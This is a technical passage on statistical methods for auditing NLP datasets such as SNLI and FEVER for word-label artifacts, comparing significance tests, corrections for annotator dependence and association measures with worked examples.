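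A stricter threshold is a poor remedy because words differ in how strongly they cluster, and a cutoff high enough for names is far too high for words that are spread evenly. To reach the intended error rate, Bestgen had to raise the cutoff so far that only 31 of more than 1,000 significant words in the real data remained significant. "Color" and "center" no longer counted as typical of American English.

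In the 2017 study, Bestgen tested for differences between two collections of a million words each, then checked whether those differences went the same way in much larger collections. The chi-squared test flagged 577 words, and the check confirmed 83% of them. At the same threshold, two tests based on whole texts flagged 122 and 104 words, and the check confirmed 99%. A word with no real difference has about an even chance of being confirmed, so the 96 chi-squared words that failed suggest that nearly 200 of the 577 were false findings and about 385 were real. Those 385 are more than three times as many words as either whole-text test found, so the whole-text tests, though much more reliable, missed many real differences.

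These error rates apply to counts of word occurrences in fairly long texts. An auditor who counts each text at most once per word avoids them, but still has to deal with groups of related texts.

### Resampling and shuffling

One remedy is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. To allow for annotators, the auditor draws whole annotators instead of single texts:

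1. Group the texts by annotator.
2. Draw annotators at random, putting each one back after the draw, until there are as many as in the dataset. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. In the texts of the drawn annotators, calculate the label's share among texts with the word, minus its share overall.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

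If the range excludes zero, the association probably does not depend on a few annotators, but the range is unreliable when only a handful of annotators used the word. Lijffijt and colleagues used a related procedure to calculate p-values, but Bestgen objects that it does not resample in a way that fits the null hypothesis. Using the bootstrap to calculate a range, as here, avoids that objection.

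A word that fails this check can still be a problem, because a classifier can exploit one person's habit in both the training and test sets if they contain texts by the same annotators. The auditor should keep such a word on the list and note that the association comes from a few annotators. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the two sets.

The other main remedy is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, developed one for finding words that are more frequent in one collection than in another. Applied to a labelled dataset, it works like this:

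1. Measure the association between the word and the label.
2. Shuffle the labels among whole texts, so that each label keeps its total.
3. Measure the association again, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count the shuffles in which the association was at least as strong as in the real data. Add one to this count and to the number of shuffles, then divide the first by the second to get the p-value.

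Mildenberger tried this on 1,844 transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates. After random relabelling, a standard test on occurrences usually flagged far more words than its nominal error rate allows, while the permutation test mostly did not. The permutation test needs a lot of computation, because the smallest p-value it can produce with N shuffles is 1/(N + 1). Reaching the threshold of Gardner and colleagues would take about 2.8 million shuffles. Mildenberger suggests using a small number of shuffles for all words and a large number for those that look promising.

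If each text counts once, shuffling labels across the whole dataset gives the same result as an ordinary exact test on the 2×2 table. Shuffling improves on that test when it is done within groups, an extension that Mildenberger sketches for collections that mix tweets and newspaper articles. Suppose a toxicity dataset draws equally on two forums, and 80% of posts are toxic on the first and 20% on the second. "Football" occurs in 90 posts from the first forum and 10 from the second, and these posts are toxic at their forum's usual rate. Then 74 of the 100 posts are toxic, against 50% overall, which gives a z-statistic of 4.8. Shuffling labels within each forum also gives about 74 toxic posts on average, so the difference between the forums accounts for the word's association with toxicity.

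An audit of crowd-written data may need both shuffling within annotators and the bootstrap. Shuffling tests whether differences between groups explain an association. If one annotator uses "sleeping" only in contradictions, the association is real within that person's texts, and the shuffle test will still detect it. The bootstrap tests whether the association would probably recur with other annotators.

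### The design effect

Survey statisticians use a simple formula for the effect of grouping. If the texts containing a word come in groups of m, the variance of the label share is larger than for independent texts by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the labels of two texts in the same group. It is 0 if the labels are unrelated and 1 if all texts in a group have the same label. Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the number of independent texts that would be equally informative, and dividing z by the square root of the design effect gives the corrected z.

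Suppose there are two equally common labels and a word with 400 occurrences, each in a different text, of which 70% have the first label. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/400) = 0.025, so z = 0.2/0.025 = 8. If the texts come from 20 annotators who wrote 20 each, the result depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent texts | Corrected z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 8.0 |
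| 0.05 | 1.95 | 205 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 38 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.8 |

At ρ = 0.5, the probability of getting the result by chance rises from below one in a quadrillion to about 7 in 1,000, which is far too high when testing thousands of words.

When groups differ in size, m should be the average size of the group that a randomly chosen text belongs to, which gives large groups more weight. The MultiNLI annotators wrote about 1,060 examples each on average, but the five most productive alone raise the weighted average above 5,300. For a word that appears in 4,000 MultiNLI examples, m would be at least 53 if everyone used the word at the same rate. Even a ρ of 0.02 would then double the variance.

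The correlation can also be negative. If a worker uses "man" in all three hypotheses for a caption, each text has a different label. In such a group ρ is −1/2, so the design effect is 1 + 2 × (−1/2) = 0. The group always adds one text to each label, so it adds no random variation to the counts.

With annotator identifiers, an auditor can estimate the design effect without guessing ρ, by dividing the bootstrap variance by the variance from the standard formula. Without identifiers, the auditor can use the formula to calculate how much dependence would overturn a result. "Nobody" has a z-statistic of about 68 in SNLI, and its 2,381 pairs would have to be worth no more than 13 independent ones to bring that down to 5. Nguyen's result for "man" as the subject of a hypothesis, with a p-value of 6 in a billion, is easier to overturn. A design effect of 4 would raise the p-value to about 0.009.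 Workers' personal habits could produce a design effect that large, but the repetition of "man" across a caption's three hypotheses has the opposite effect. To find out which influence is stronger, an auditor would need to know who wrote each hypothesis and for which caption.

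## Choosing a significance test

The common tests all compare the number of texts that have both the word and the label with the number expected if the two were unrelated. They differ in how they convert the difference into a p-value. For a common word they almost always lead to the same conclusion, but for a rare word or a rare label their p-values can differ by a factor of millions. All of them require the texts to be independent of one another, including, as Bestgen points out, tests with "exact" in their names.

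### The z-test and the exact binomial test

Suppose a word occurs in n texts and k of them have the label, so the observed share is p̂ = k/n. The null hypothesis is that each of the n texts has the label with probability p0. The count k then behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, which statisticians call a binomial distribution. The z-statistic divides the gap between the two shares by the standard error:

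z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

In the SNLI counts from Serrano and colleagues, the gap for "nobody" is 0.9945 − 0.3333 = 0.6612. The standard error is √(1/3 × 2/3 / 2,381) = 0.00966, so z is about 68.

The z-test computes a p-value by approximating the binomial distribution with a normal curve, which is accurate when n is large. Gardner and colleagues use a one-sided version that tests only for shares above p0, because in their model of biased data collection a bias can only raise a label's share. With two labels, running the one-sided test on each label covers deviations in both directions, because if one label's share is too low, the other's is too high.

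The exact binomial test has the same null hypothesis but does without the normal curve. It adds up the binomial probabilities of k and every larger count:

p-value = Σ C(n, i) × p0^i × (1 − p0)^(n − i), for i from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i texts out of n. Most statistical software can calculate the sum in one step as I(k, n − k + 1), where I is the regularized incomplete beta function evaluated at p0. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses this formula to detect hidden marks in machine-written text by counting how many words come from a secret list. That problem has the same form as testing a word–label association, and the z-test proved unreliable for it when texts were short or repetitive.

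For "nobody", the exact p-value is about 10^−1098, and the normal approximation gives about 10^−1019. The approximation is off by 79 orders of magnitude, but the association is clearly significant either way. Ordinary software rounds both values to zero, so an auditor who wants to rank such words should use z or the logarithm of the p-value.

### Pearson's chi-squared test

Pearson's statistic compares observed counts (O) with expected counts (E) and adds up the results:

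X² = Σ (O − E)²/E

The goodness-of-fit version looks only at the texts that contain the word. It has one term per label, and each expected count is n times the label's null proportion. If one label is set against all the others together, there are two terms, and X² equals z². To see why, let d = k − np0 be the excess of the label. The other labels must fall short by the same amount, so

X² = d²/(np0) + d²/(n(1 − p0)) = d²/(np0(1 − p0)) = z²

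For "nobody", the two terms, 3,123 and 1,561, add up to 4,684, the square of z = 68.4. Squaring removes the sign of z, so the chi-squared p-value is two-sided and twice the one-sided p-value for the same excess.

With three or more labels, a single test can also cover all of them. Suppose a word occurs in 90 texts from a dataset with three balanced labels, and 45 of those texts have the first label, 45 the second and none the third. A one-sided z-test of the first or the second label gives z = 3.4 and a p-value of about 0.0004, which is weak evidence when testing thousands of words. The chi-squared statistic for all three labels is 7.5 + 7.5 + 30 = 45, with a p-value below 1 in a billion. Most of the evidence comes from the missing label, which the one-sided tests ignore. The combined test does not identify which label is responsible, so the auditor still needs to run the single-label tests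 afterwards.

The independence version uses the full 2×2 table and doesn't require choosing a p0. Its null hypothesis is that the label is equally common among texts with and without the word. The expected count in each cell is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of texts. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (September 2026) uses this version. It divides articles at their median score and tests whether each word occurs in a different proportion of the higher-scoring and lower-scoring ones.

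For "nobody", the independence test gives X² = 4,702, slightly more than the 4,684 above. If p0 is the label's share in the whole dataset of N texts, the two statistics are related by

X² (independence) = z² / (1 − n/N)

The difference arises because the overall share includes the word's own texts, which pull the overall share towards the word's share. This hardly matters for "nobody", which occurs in 0.4% of pairs. For a word that occurs in half of all texts, z² is half the correct value, so very common words need the 2×2 test.

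### G² and Fisher's exact test

The log-likelihood ratio statistic, G², uses the same table and expected counts in a different formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

G² = 2 Σ O × ln(O/E)

Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, introduced it to language research. It compares two explanations of the labels. In one, texts with and without the word each have their own label share, which for "nobody" would be 99.5% and 33.1%. In the other, all texts have the same share, 33.3%. The likelihood of an explanation is the probability that it gives to the labels we actually observe. For k labels in n texts with share p, this is

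L(p, k, n) = p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

leaving out a factor that cancels. Two separate shares always fit at least as well as one common share, and G² is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods. For "nobody" it is about 5,071. If the null hypothesis holds and the expected counts are large enough, G² follows the same chi-squared distribution as X², so the auditor can use the same cutoffs.

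Dunning also showed that replacing the binomial distribution with a normal curve in this derivation gives Pearson's statistic. Moore points out in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* that G² is 2N times the mutual information between the two variables, which is the average amount of information that one provides about the other. Doubling a dataset therefore doubles G² even if the association is no stronger.

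Fisher's exact test has the same null hypothesis as the 2×2 chi-squared test but needs no approximation. It treats the totals of the table as fixed: N texts, of which M have the label and n contain the word. If word and label are unrelated, the n texts are a random draw from all N, and the probability that exactly k of them have the label is

P(k) = C(M, k) × C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n)

The one-sided p-value is the sum of P(k) and the probabilities of all larger counts. Pedersen (1996), in *Fishing for Exactness*, illustrates this with Fisher's original problem, in which a woman tastes eight cups of tea and has to pick out the four where the milk went in first. If she gets three of the four right, the p-value is 17/70, or about 0.24, because a guesser would get exactly three right with probability 16/70 and all four with probability 1/70. A guesser would therefore do at least this well about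 one time in four, though Pedersen takes the result as a sign that she was not guessing.

For a rare word in a large dataset, Fisher's test gives almost the same p-value as the exact binomial test with p0 set to the overall label share. Drawing a dozen texts out of half a million barely changes the label share among the rest.

### What happens with rare words

Suppose a dataset has three balanced labels, and a word occurs in 12 texts, 9 of which have the same label. The expected count for that label is 4, z is 3.06, and the normal curve gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0011. To find the exact p-value, we can count outcomes. Each of the 12 texts could have any of the three labels, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 equally likely outcomes. Of these, 1,760 have exactly nine texts with the label, 264 have ten, 24 have eleven and one has twelve. The total is 2,049, so the exact p-value is 0.0039,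 about three and a half times the normal estimate.

The normal curve is symmetric, but a binomial distribution with p0 below 1/2 has a longer upper tail, so the normal approximation underestimates the probability of large counts. The curve is also continuous, while counts are whole numbers. The continuity correction, the usual remedy for this second problem, moves the observed count half a unit towards the expected count. This raises the p-value to 0.0029, which is still too small.

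The table below compares one-sided p-values for this word and two others. The p-values in the G² column come from the chi-squared distribution, and Fisher's test would match the last column in any large dataset.

| Texts with the label | Label share (p0) | Expected count | z-test | G² | Exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 | 1/3 | 4 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 630 | 1 in 260 |
| 23 of 30 | 1/3 | 10 | 1 in 4.2 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 680,000 |
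| 2 of 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 in 590 | 1 in 230 |

In the last row, the z-test would rank two labels in ten texts among the strongest findings in the dataset, although the evidence is weak. Dunning showed the same failure on about 32,000 words of text from a Swiss bank, looking for pairs of words that occur together unusually often. The top pairs by X² occurred only once, such as "window frames". The top pairs by G² were "the swiss", "can be" and "previous year". All but 11 of the 2,693 pairs were too rare for the chi-squared test.

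Dunning's warning applies less to most label audits than to word pairs, because two rare words are very unlikely to occur together by chance, while a label that covers a third of the texts is common. In SNLI, the z-test moderately overstates the evidence for rare words. It fails badly only when the label itself is rare, as the toxic label is in many collections of comments.

Whether G² solves the problem is disputed. Moore cites a statistics textbook by Alan Agresti, according to which X² remains valid in sparser tables than G², and either test can be unreliable if expected counts are below 5. In all three examples above, G² is closer than X² to the exact answer but still overstates the evidence by a factor of about two and a half.

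Moore compared G² with Fisher's test on 19.5 million pairs of English and French words from translated parliamentary records. The exact p-values were close to e^−(G²/2 + 1.15), with a typical error of less than a factor of two. For the word with 9 of 12 texts, this formula gives 0.0041, which is much more accurate than the chi-squared p-value, although Moore fitted the formula to a different kind of data. When Moore used it to estimate how many pairs above a cutoff were due to chance, the estimates were too low by a factor of up to eight. Fisher's test took only 16% more computing time, and Moore concluded that there was no reason to use the approximation.

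### Rules about minimum expected counts

Textbooks often say that the chi-squared test requires expected counts of at least 5. In a large dataset, the smallest expected count for a word is nearly always the number of texts that contain it times the share of the rarest label. Under this rule, the test could be used for any word that occurs in at least 15 SNLI pairs, but in a dataset where 1% of the texts are toxic, a word would have to occur in at least 500 texts.

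*The Tale of Cochran's Rule* (Kroonenberg and Verbeek, 2018) traces the rule to William Cochran's papers of the 1950s and shows that it was originally more precise. For tables larger than 2×2, Cochran allowed expected counts as low as 1, as long as no more than about a fifth of the cells were below 5. The aim was for the exact p-value to lie between 0.04 and 0.06 when the chi-squared test gives 0.05. For 2×2 tables, Cochran recommended Fisher's test if there were fewer than 20 observations, or if there were fewer than 40 and an expected count was below 5. Otherwise, Cochran recommended the chi-squared test with the continuity correction.

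Kroonenberg and Verbeek checked these rules by calculating exact p-values for more than a million tables with fixed totals. In 2×2 tables, the true error rate stayed between 3% and 7%, at a nominal rate of 5%, only when the smallest expected count was at least 15. Small changes in the totals could shift the true rate. With 32 observations in two equal groups, it was 3.2% if the other variable split them 15 to 17, 7.3% if it split them 14 to 18, and 2.9% if it split them 13 to 19. They recommend an exact test for all 2×2 tables, because it takes so little time, and for 2×3 tables, such as those comparing texts with and without a word across three labels. In their example of 12 patients and three treatments, the chi-squared p-value is 0.0498 and the exact one is 0.12.

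Rayson, Berridge and Francis (2004) used simulations in *Extending the Cochran rule for the comparison of word frequencies between corpora* to compare how chi-squared and G² behave on word counts. They concluded that G² is preferable and can be used with expected counts as low as 1 if the significance level is 0.01% (a G² of at least 15.13). Kroonenberg and Verbeek object that the paper seems to apply Cochran's rule for larger tables to 2×2 tables, but their objection concerns the history of the rule, not the simulations.

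A calculation for a rare label supports the preference for G². Suppose 1% of texts have the label and an unrelated word occurs in 100 texts, so the expected count is 1. The chi-squared statistic exceeds 15.13 if five or more of those 100 texts have the label, which happens by chance 0.34% of the time, 34 times the intended rate of 0.01%. G² exceeds 15.13 only if seven or more have it, which happens 0.007% of the time.

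None of the traditional rules was designed for the thresholds used in an audit. Cochran's rule applies to significance levels of 5% and 1%, whereas Gardner and colleagues required a p-value below about 1 in 2.8 million, far out in the tail, where the normal approximation is less accurate. The word with 23 of 30 texts in the table above has an expected count of 10, twice the textbook minimum. It passes the z-test at that threshold, but its exact p-value is four times the threshold.

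### Uniform or observed label shares

Gardner and colleagues set p0 to 1/3 in SNLI because they define an artifact as a departure from equal label shares. The choice hardly matters in SNLI, since the three labels make up 33.4%, 33.3% and 33.3% of the training pairs. Even for a word that appears in 100,000 pairs and is unrelated to the label, using the label's observed share instead of 1/3 would change z by less than 0.5.

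The choice of p0 matters in unbalanced datasets. Suppose 60% of texts have one label and 40% the other. A word unrelated to the label that occurs in 1,000 texts will have about 600 with the first label. Against a uniform p0 of 1/2, its z-statistic is (0.6 − 0.5)/√(0.25/1,000) = 6.3, and the p-value is about 1 in 8 billion. Every sufficiently common unrelated word would be flagged because of an imbalance that is already visible in the label totals. A uniform p0 can also hide real associations. If a word's 1,000 texts are split evenly between the two labels, the word is clearly associated with the rarer label, since z is 6.5 against that label's actual share of 40%, but z is 0 against 1/2.

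For this reason, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023), in *CKBP v2*, applied the z-test with p0 set to each label's observed share of the dataset. Their data consists of about 5,000 statements of everyday knowledge, which experts labelled as plausible or implausible, and only about 22% are plausible. The researchers also skipped words that occur fewer than 20 times because they considered such words not statistically significant. This cutoff is too strict for the plausible label, since a word that occurs nine times, always in plausible statements, would pass an exact test at their significance threshold.

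The z-test can also be too strict, as their dataset shows. When a label is very common, the binomial distribution has its long tail on the lower side, so the normal curve can understate the evidence for an excess. At Fang and colleagues' threshold, a word that occurs only in implausible statements needs 53 occurrences to pass an exact test but 75 to pass the z-test.

Even a label's observed share of the texts can be a poor null proportion if text length differs between labels. If two labels are equally common but texts with the first are 50% longer on average, an unrelated word will have about 60% of its occurrences in those texts. An auditor who counts occurrences can correct for this by setting p0 to the label's share of all words instead of all texts. The 2×2 tables that Bestgen describes for comparing collections already make this correction, because they include the total number of words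 in each collection. An auditor who counts texts can instead compare texts of similar length. The difference in length may itself be an artifact, but it is not evidence that the particular word is one.

### Which test to use

Exact tests are fast, so the simplest policy is to run one for every word and label and report z alongside it for ranking. The approximate tests are still useful for common words and for testing several labels together.

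| Situation | Test | Null proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Common word, with expected counts well above 15 | z-test or chi-squared; near the threshold, an exact test | Observed label share |
| Word in a large part of all texts | 2×2 chi-squared or G² | None needed |
| Rare word | Exact binomial or Fisher's test | Observed share for the binomial test; none needed for Fisher's |
| Many labels | Chi-squared or G² on all labels, then an exact test for each label; with small expected counts, simulate the combined p-value | Observed share of each label |
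| Unbalanced labels | Fisher's test, above all if the label is rare | None needed |
| Dataset that is meant to have equal label shares for every word | Exact binomial test | Uniform, after checking that the label totals are balanced |

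## Measuring how strong an association is

A test statistic depends on both the strength of an association and the amount of data, so a strong association based on few occurrences can get the same score as a weak one based on many. *What do (some of) our association measures measure (most)?* (Gries, 2022) compares two words from the campaign speeches of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. "Hillaryclinton", part of a web address, occurs 26 times in Clinton's speeches and never in Trump's. "About" occurs 579 times in Clinton's speeches and 1,386 times in Trump's, but Trump's are almost four times as long in total. The test statistic G² is about 82 for both words, although "hillaryclinton" identifies the speaker with certainty and "about" hardly helps to identify the speaker.

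An audit therefore needs a measure of strength as well, but the available measures can rank the same words in very different orders.

### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares a label's share among texts with the word to its share overall:

PMI(w, l) = ln( p(l | w) / p(l) )

PMI is 0 if the label's share among texts containing the word equals its share among all texts, and positive if the label is more common with the word. In SNLI, where each label has a share of about 1/3, a word that occurs only in contradictions has a PMI of ln 3, or 1.10, which is the maximum. The maximum is higher for rarer labels. It is 4.6 for a label that covers 1% of texts and 0.5 for one that covers 60%, so a single PMI cutoff for all labels makes little sense in an unbalanced dataset.

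Gardner and colleagues point out that if the labels are balanced, ranking words by PMI is the same as ranking them by label share. The ranking ignores how many texts contain each word, so words that occur only once end up at the top. Researchers who use PMI usually add a minimum count, which Gardner and colleagues criticize as arbitrary.

Gururangan and colleagues dealt with rare words by smoothing, which means adding a constant, in their case 100, to every count before calculating PMI. For example, if 9 of the 12 hypotheses containing a word are contradictions, the raw share is 75% and the PMI is 0.81. Adding 100 to the count for each of the three labels lowers the share to 109/312, or 35%, and the PMI to 0.05. A word with 9,000 contradictions among 12,000 hypotheses has the same raw PMI, but smoothing only lowers it to 0.80. The constant is as arbitrary as a minimum count, but its effect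 fades gradually as words become more common.

Even after this smoothing, the top words were not very frequent. None of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2% of contradiction hypotheses. A high PMI indicates that a word is a good clue to the label, but a classifier can use that clue only in texts that contain the word.

### Local mutual information

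Local mutual information (LMI) takes frequency into account by multiplying PMI by the proportion of the data in which word and label occur together:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × ln( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, applied it to FEVER, a dataset of claims that a model has to check against evidence from Wikipedia. A BERT model that saw only the claims was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. To find out why, the researchers ranked bigrams (two-word sequences) by LMI, because a ranking by label share favours rare ones. These were some of the top ten for claims that the evidence refutes:

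| Bigram | LMI in training data (millionths) | Share refuted, training data | Share refuted, development data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "did not" | 1,478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| "yet to" | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| "does not" | 680 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| "to be" | 438 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| "unable to" | 369 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Most of the ten are forms of negation, which annotators used to turn true claims into false ones. The pattern also holds in the development data, a separate part of the dataset, so it is not an accident of the training sample. Schuster and colleagues also considered whether the claim-only model might be using world knowledge to judge which claims are true. They trained another claim-only model with and without word representations learned from other text, which are a source of such knowledge. Accuracy was 57.3% with them and 54.1% without, so world knowledge seems to explain only a small part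 of the result.

"To be" has a higher LMI than "unable to" even though it is a much weaker clue, so it must occur more than twice as often. Very common phrases can reach the top of an LMI ranking this way. When *FaVIQ* (2021) ranked FEVER's bigrams for supported claims, the top six were "is a", "a film", "of the", "is an", "in the" and "in a". LMI rankings are therefore hard to interpret without the label shares. *DialFact* (2021), a fact-checking dataset for dialogue, reports both. Its top bigrams for refuted claims are mostly about particular topics and have low shares, which its creators took as a sign that the data have no obvious word bias. *AmbiFC* (2021) combines LMI with a minimum of 50 occurrences and the entropy of the labels, which is 0 if a bigram always has the same label and 1 bit if two labels are equally common.

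*Fool Me Twice* (2021) compares the top bigrams in the training and development data of its dataset, which was collected through a game. None of these bigrams strongly predicted the refuted label in both splits, whereas many of FEVER's did. Comparing splits is useful for any measure, because the top of a long ranking always includes some words that are there partly by chance.

### Log-frequency LMI

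Román Jaimes reduces the influence of frequency by replacing it with its logarithm:

LF-LMI(w, l) = ln( count(w, l) ) × ln( p(l | w) / p(l) )

For contradiction in SNLI, five of the top 15 bigrams by ordinary LMI have label shares below 0.5. In the top 15 by log-frequency LMI, the lowest share is 0.83. The log-frequency list also contains five negation bigrams, such as "no one" and "is no", while the ordinary LMI list contains only one, "nobody is".

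Because logarithms grow slowly, log-frequency LMI ranks bigrams almost as PMI does, with a small bonus for frequency. A bigram that occurs once scores 0, which removes the worst noise. But a bigram that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, scores 2.5, more than "in the", which scores about 2.2 with 33,127 occurrences. Ten contradictions out of ten happen by chance about once in 59,000 tries, which is weak evidence when there are tens of thousands of bigrams. Log-frequency LMI is useful for finding phrases to examine, but its scores can't be read directly as probabilities, numbers of texts or degrees of certainty.

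### The odds ratio

The odds of a label are the number of texts with the label divided by the number without it. The odds ratio compares the odds in the two rows of a 2×2 table. If a and b are the numbers of texts containing the word with and without the label, and c and d are the same numbers for texts that lack the word, then

odds ratio = (a/b) / (c/d)

An odds ratio of 1 means that the word and the label are unrelated. In SNLI, the odds of contradiction for sentence pairs containing "nobody" are 2,368 to 13, or about 182. For pairs without the word, they are 180,819 to 366,167, or about 0.49, so the odds ratio is 369.

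The 95% confidence interval is easiest to calculate on the logarithm, whose standard error is approximately

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

For "nobody", the standard error of the log odds ratio is 0.278. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 214 to 636. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smallest cell, the 13 pairs with other labels. If a cell is empty, the usual remedy is to add 0.5 to all four cells.

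The formula assumes the texts are independent. If they come in groups, the standard error has to be multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With a design effect of 4, the interval for "nobody" would run from about 124 to 1,100.

Gries recommends using the logarithm of the odds ratio to measure association alone and reporting frequency next to it. Multiplying every cell of an example table by ten increased G² tenfold but left the log odds ratio at 7.3. Unlike PMI, the odds ratio has no ceiling. If a word's label share in SNLI rises from 86% to 99.5%, its PMI increases only from 0.95 to 1.09, but its odds ratio increases from about 12 to about 400. Whether that is an advantage depends on the purpose, because the large increase can exaggerate how much more the word helps a classifier. A classifier that guesses the label from the word gains less than 14 percentage points of accuracy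 on texts containing that word.

### Cohen's w

Cohen's w is the effect size that belongs to the chi-squared test. It is the square root of X²/n, so it removes the sample size from the test statistic. For one label against the rest,

w = |p̂ − p0| / √(p0(1 − p0))

which is the size of the z-statistic divided by √n. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 a medium one and 0.5 a large one. With more than two labels, a single w can summarize all the differences between observed and expected shares. It needs only the shares, so a reader can calculate it for the ten SNLI words that Nguyen tested, although the paper reports no effect size.

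Software often reports a similar number called phi or Cramér's V. For a 2×2 table, both are the square root of X²/N, where N counts all texts, not just those containing the word. This makes a large difference for rare words. The bigram "nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions, has a w of 1.41 but a phi of only 0.08, below the conventional benchmark for a small effect, because it is missing from more than 99% of the pairs.

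It therefore helps to report phi together with the difference between the two shares. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) does this for Reddit posts, testing whether posts about AI detectors more often express negative emotions. Since some people had posted more than once, the researchers repeated the analysis with one post per author. Phi was then 0.11, and the difference in shares fell from 13.2 to 10.8 percentage points. They emphasize effect sizes because these are less sensitive than p-values to repeated authors, but the drop shows that effect sizes are still somewhat sensitive to them.

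### Four bigrams, three rankings

Román Jaimes's figures for four SNLI bigrams show how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives each bigram's total occurrences across all three labels, so multiplying by the share gives the number in contradictions. The LMI values come from the paper and use raw counts instead of proportions, so they are not comparable with those for FEVER. The other measures, except for the first two log-frequency scores, are calculated from the counts and rounded shares. The odds ratios treat each occurrence as a separate pair.

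| | "nobody is" | "is sleeping" | "in the" | "man is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 1,784 | 3,737 | 33,127 | 56,721 |
| Share contradiction | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| PMI | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Log-frequency LMI | 8.3 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Odds ratio | 7,200 | 12.5 | 1.48 | 1.14 |
| 95% interval | 450 to 115,000 | 11.4 to 13.7 | 1.45 to 1.52 | 1.12 to 1.16 |
| Cohen's w | 1.41 | 1.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
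| LMI | 1,962 | 3,097 | 3,269 | 1,472 |
| Extra contradictions | 1,200 | 2,000 | 2,900 | 1,500 |
| z | 60 | 68 | 33 | 13 |

PMI, log-frequency LMI, the odds ratio and Cohen's w all rank "nobody is" first, while LMI ranks "in the" first and z ranks "is sleeping" first.

Frequency affects these measures differently because they scale the excess contradictions differently. The excess is the number of contradictions beyond the third that we would expect by chance. For "in the", we would expect about 11,000 contradictions and find about 13,900, an excess of 2,900. Dividing the excess by the number of occurrences gives the gap between the observed and expected shares, which determines PMI and w. Dividing it by the square root of the number of occurrences, and by a constant, gives z. LMI doesn't divide the excess, and for weak associations it is close to the excess itself. Frequency therefore has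 no effect on PMI and w, a moderate effect on z and a large effect on LMI.

LMI on raw counts is also one term of the G² formula, O × ln(O/E), without the factor of 2. G² adds a second term for the other two labels. For "in the", the contradiction term is about 3,200 and the second term is about −2,700, so they mostly cancel. For "nobody is", the second term is 0 because the bigram never occurs with another label. Because LMI omits the second term, it makes a common phrase with a slight skew look much more important than a significance test would.

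Each ranking answers a different question:

- **Which phrase is the surest clue to the label?** "Nobody is", according to the label share, PMI, the odds ratio or w.
- **Which phrase affects the most examples?** "In the", according to LMI. The number of extra contradictions answers this more directly and is easier to explain.
- **For which phrase is the evidence of an association strongest?** "Is sleeping", according to z.

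The third question matters least here, since all four associations are far too strong to be due to chance, but it matters much more for rare words. Someone looking for habits of the crowd workers should start with the most reliable clues. Someone who wants to know how much accuracy a classifier could gain needs both the share and the number of examples. If a sentence contains "in the", "contradiction" is the best guess, but that guess is wrong 58% of the time.

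Gries found that G² mostly reflects frequency. For nouns that follow "fast", "quick", "rapid" or "swift" in the British National Corpus, the frequency of the pair explained 93% to 98% of the variation in G², and the log odds ratio explained 3% to 6%. The problem is less severe for these SNLI bigrams, since the most frequent one, "man is", has the lowest z. Word pairs are usually rare, so even a few joint occurrences far exceed the number expected by chance. But a third of SNLI sentence pairs are contradictions, so a bigram will often occur with that label by chance.

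### Log-odds with a Dirichlet prior

The odds ratio has the same weakness as PMI with rare words. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, showed this by looking for words that distinguished Republicans from Democrats in US Senate speeches about abortion. The words with the most extreme log odds ratios were obscure, such as "Chinese" and "bankruptcy". They argue that setting a minimum frequency is a poor remedy, because the list then fills up with words that barely meet it. Ranking by the difference in proportions instead favored very common words, with "to" as the top Democratic word and "the" as the top Republican one.

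Their solution has two parts. They add imaginary occurrences of each word to both groups, then divide the log odds ratio by its standard error. The imaginary occurrences represent a Dirichlet prior, an assumption about how common each word is before looking at the differences between groups. For labels A and B, let y be a word's count under a label and n the label's total number of words. If α is the number of imaginary occurrences of the word and α0 the total for all words, the log odds ratio is

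δ = ln[ (y_A + α) / (n_A + α0 − y_A − α) ] − ln[ (y_B + α) / (n_B + α0 − y_B − α) ]

and its standard error is approximately √(1/(y_A + α) + 1/(y_B + α)).

In their preferred version, α is proportional to how common the word is in the whole collection. Suppose each label has a million words, and the prior adds another million to each. Every word then gains half of its total count under both labels. Three invented words show the effect:

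| | Rare word | Common word | Function word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts under A and B | 9 and 1 | 900 and 100 | 10,200 and 9,800 |
| Log odds ratio | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.04 |
| z without the prior | 2.1 | 21 | 2.8 |
| Counts with the prior | 14 and 6 | 1,400 and 600 | 20,200 and 19,800 |
| New log odds ratio | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| New standard error | 0.49 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| z with the prior | 1.7 | 17 | 2.0 |

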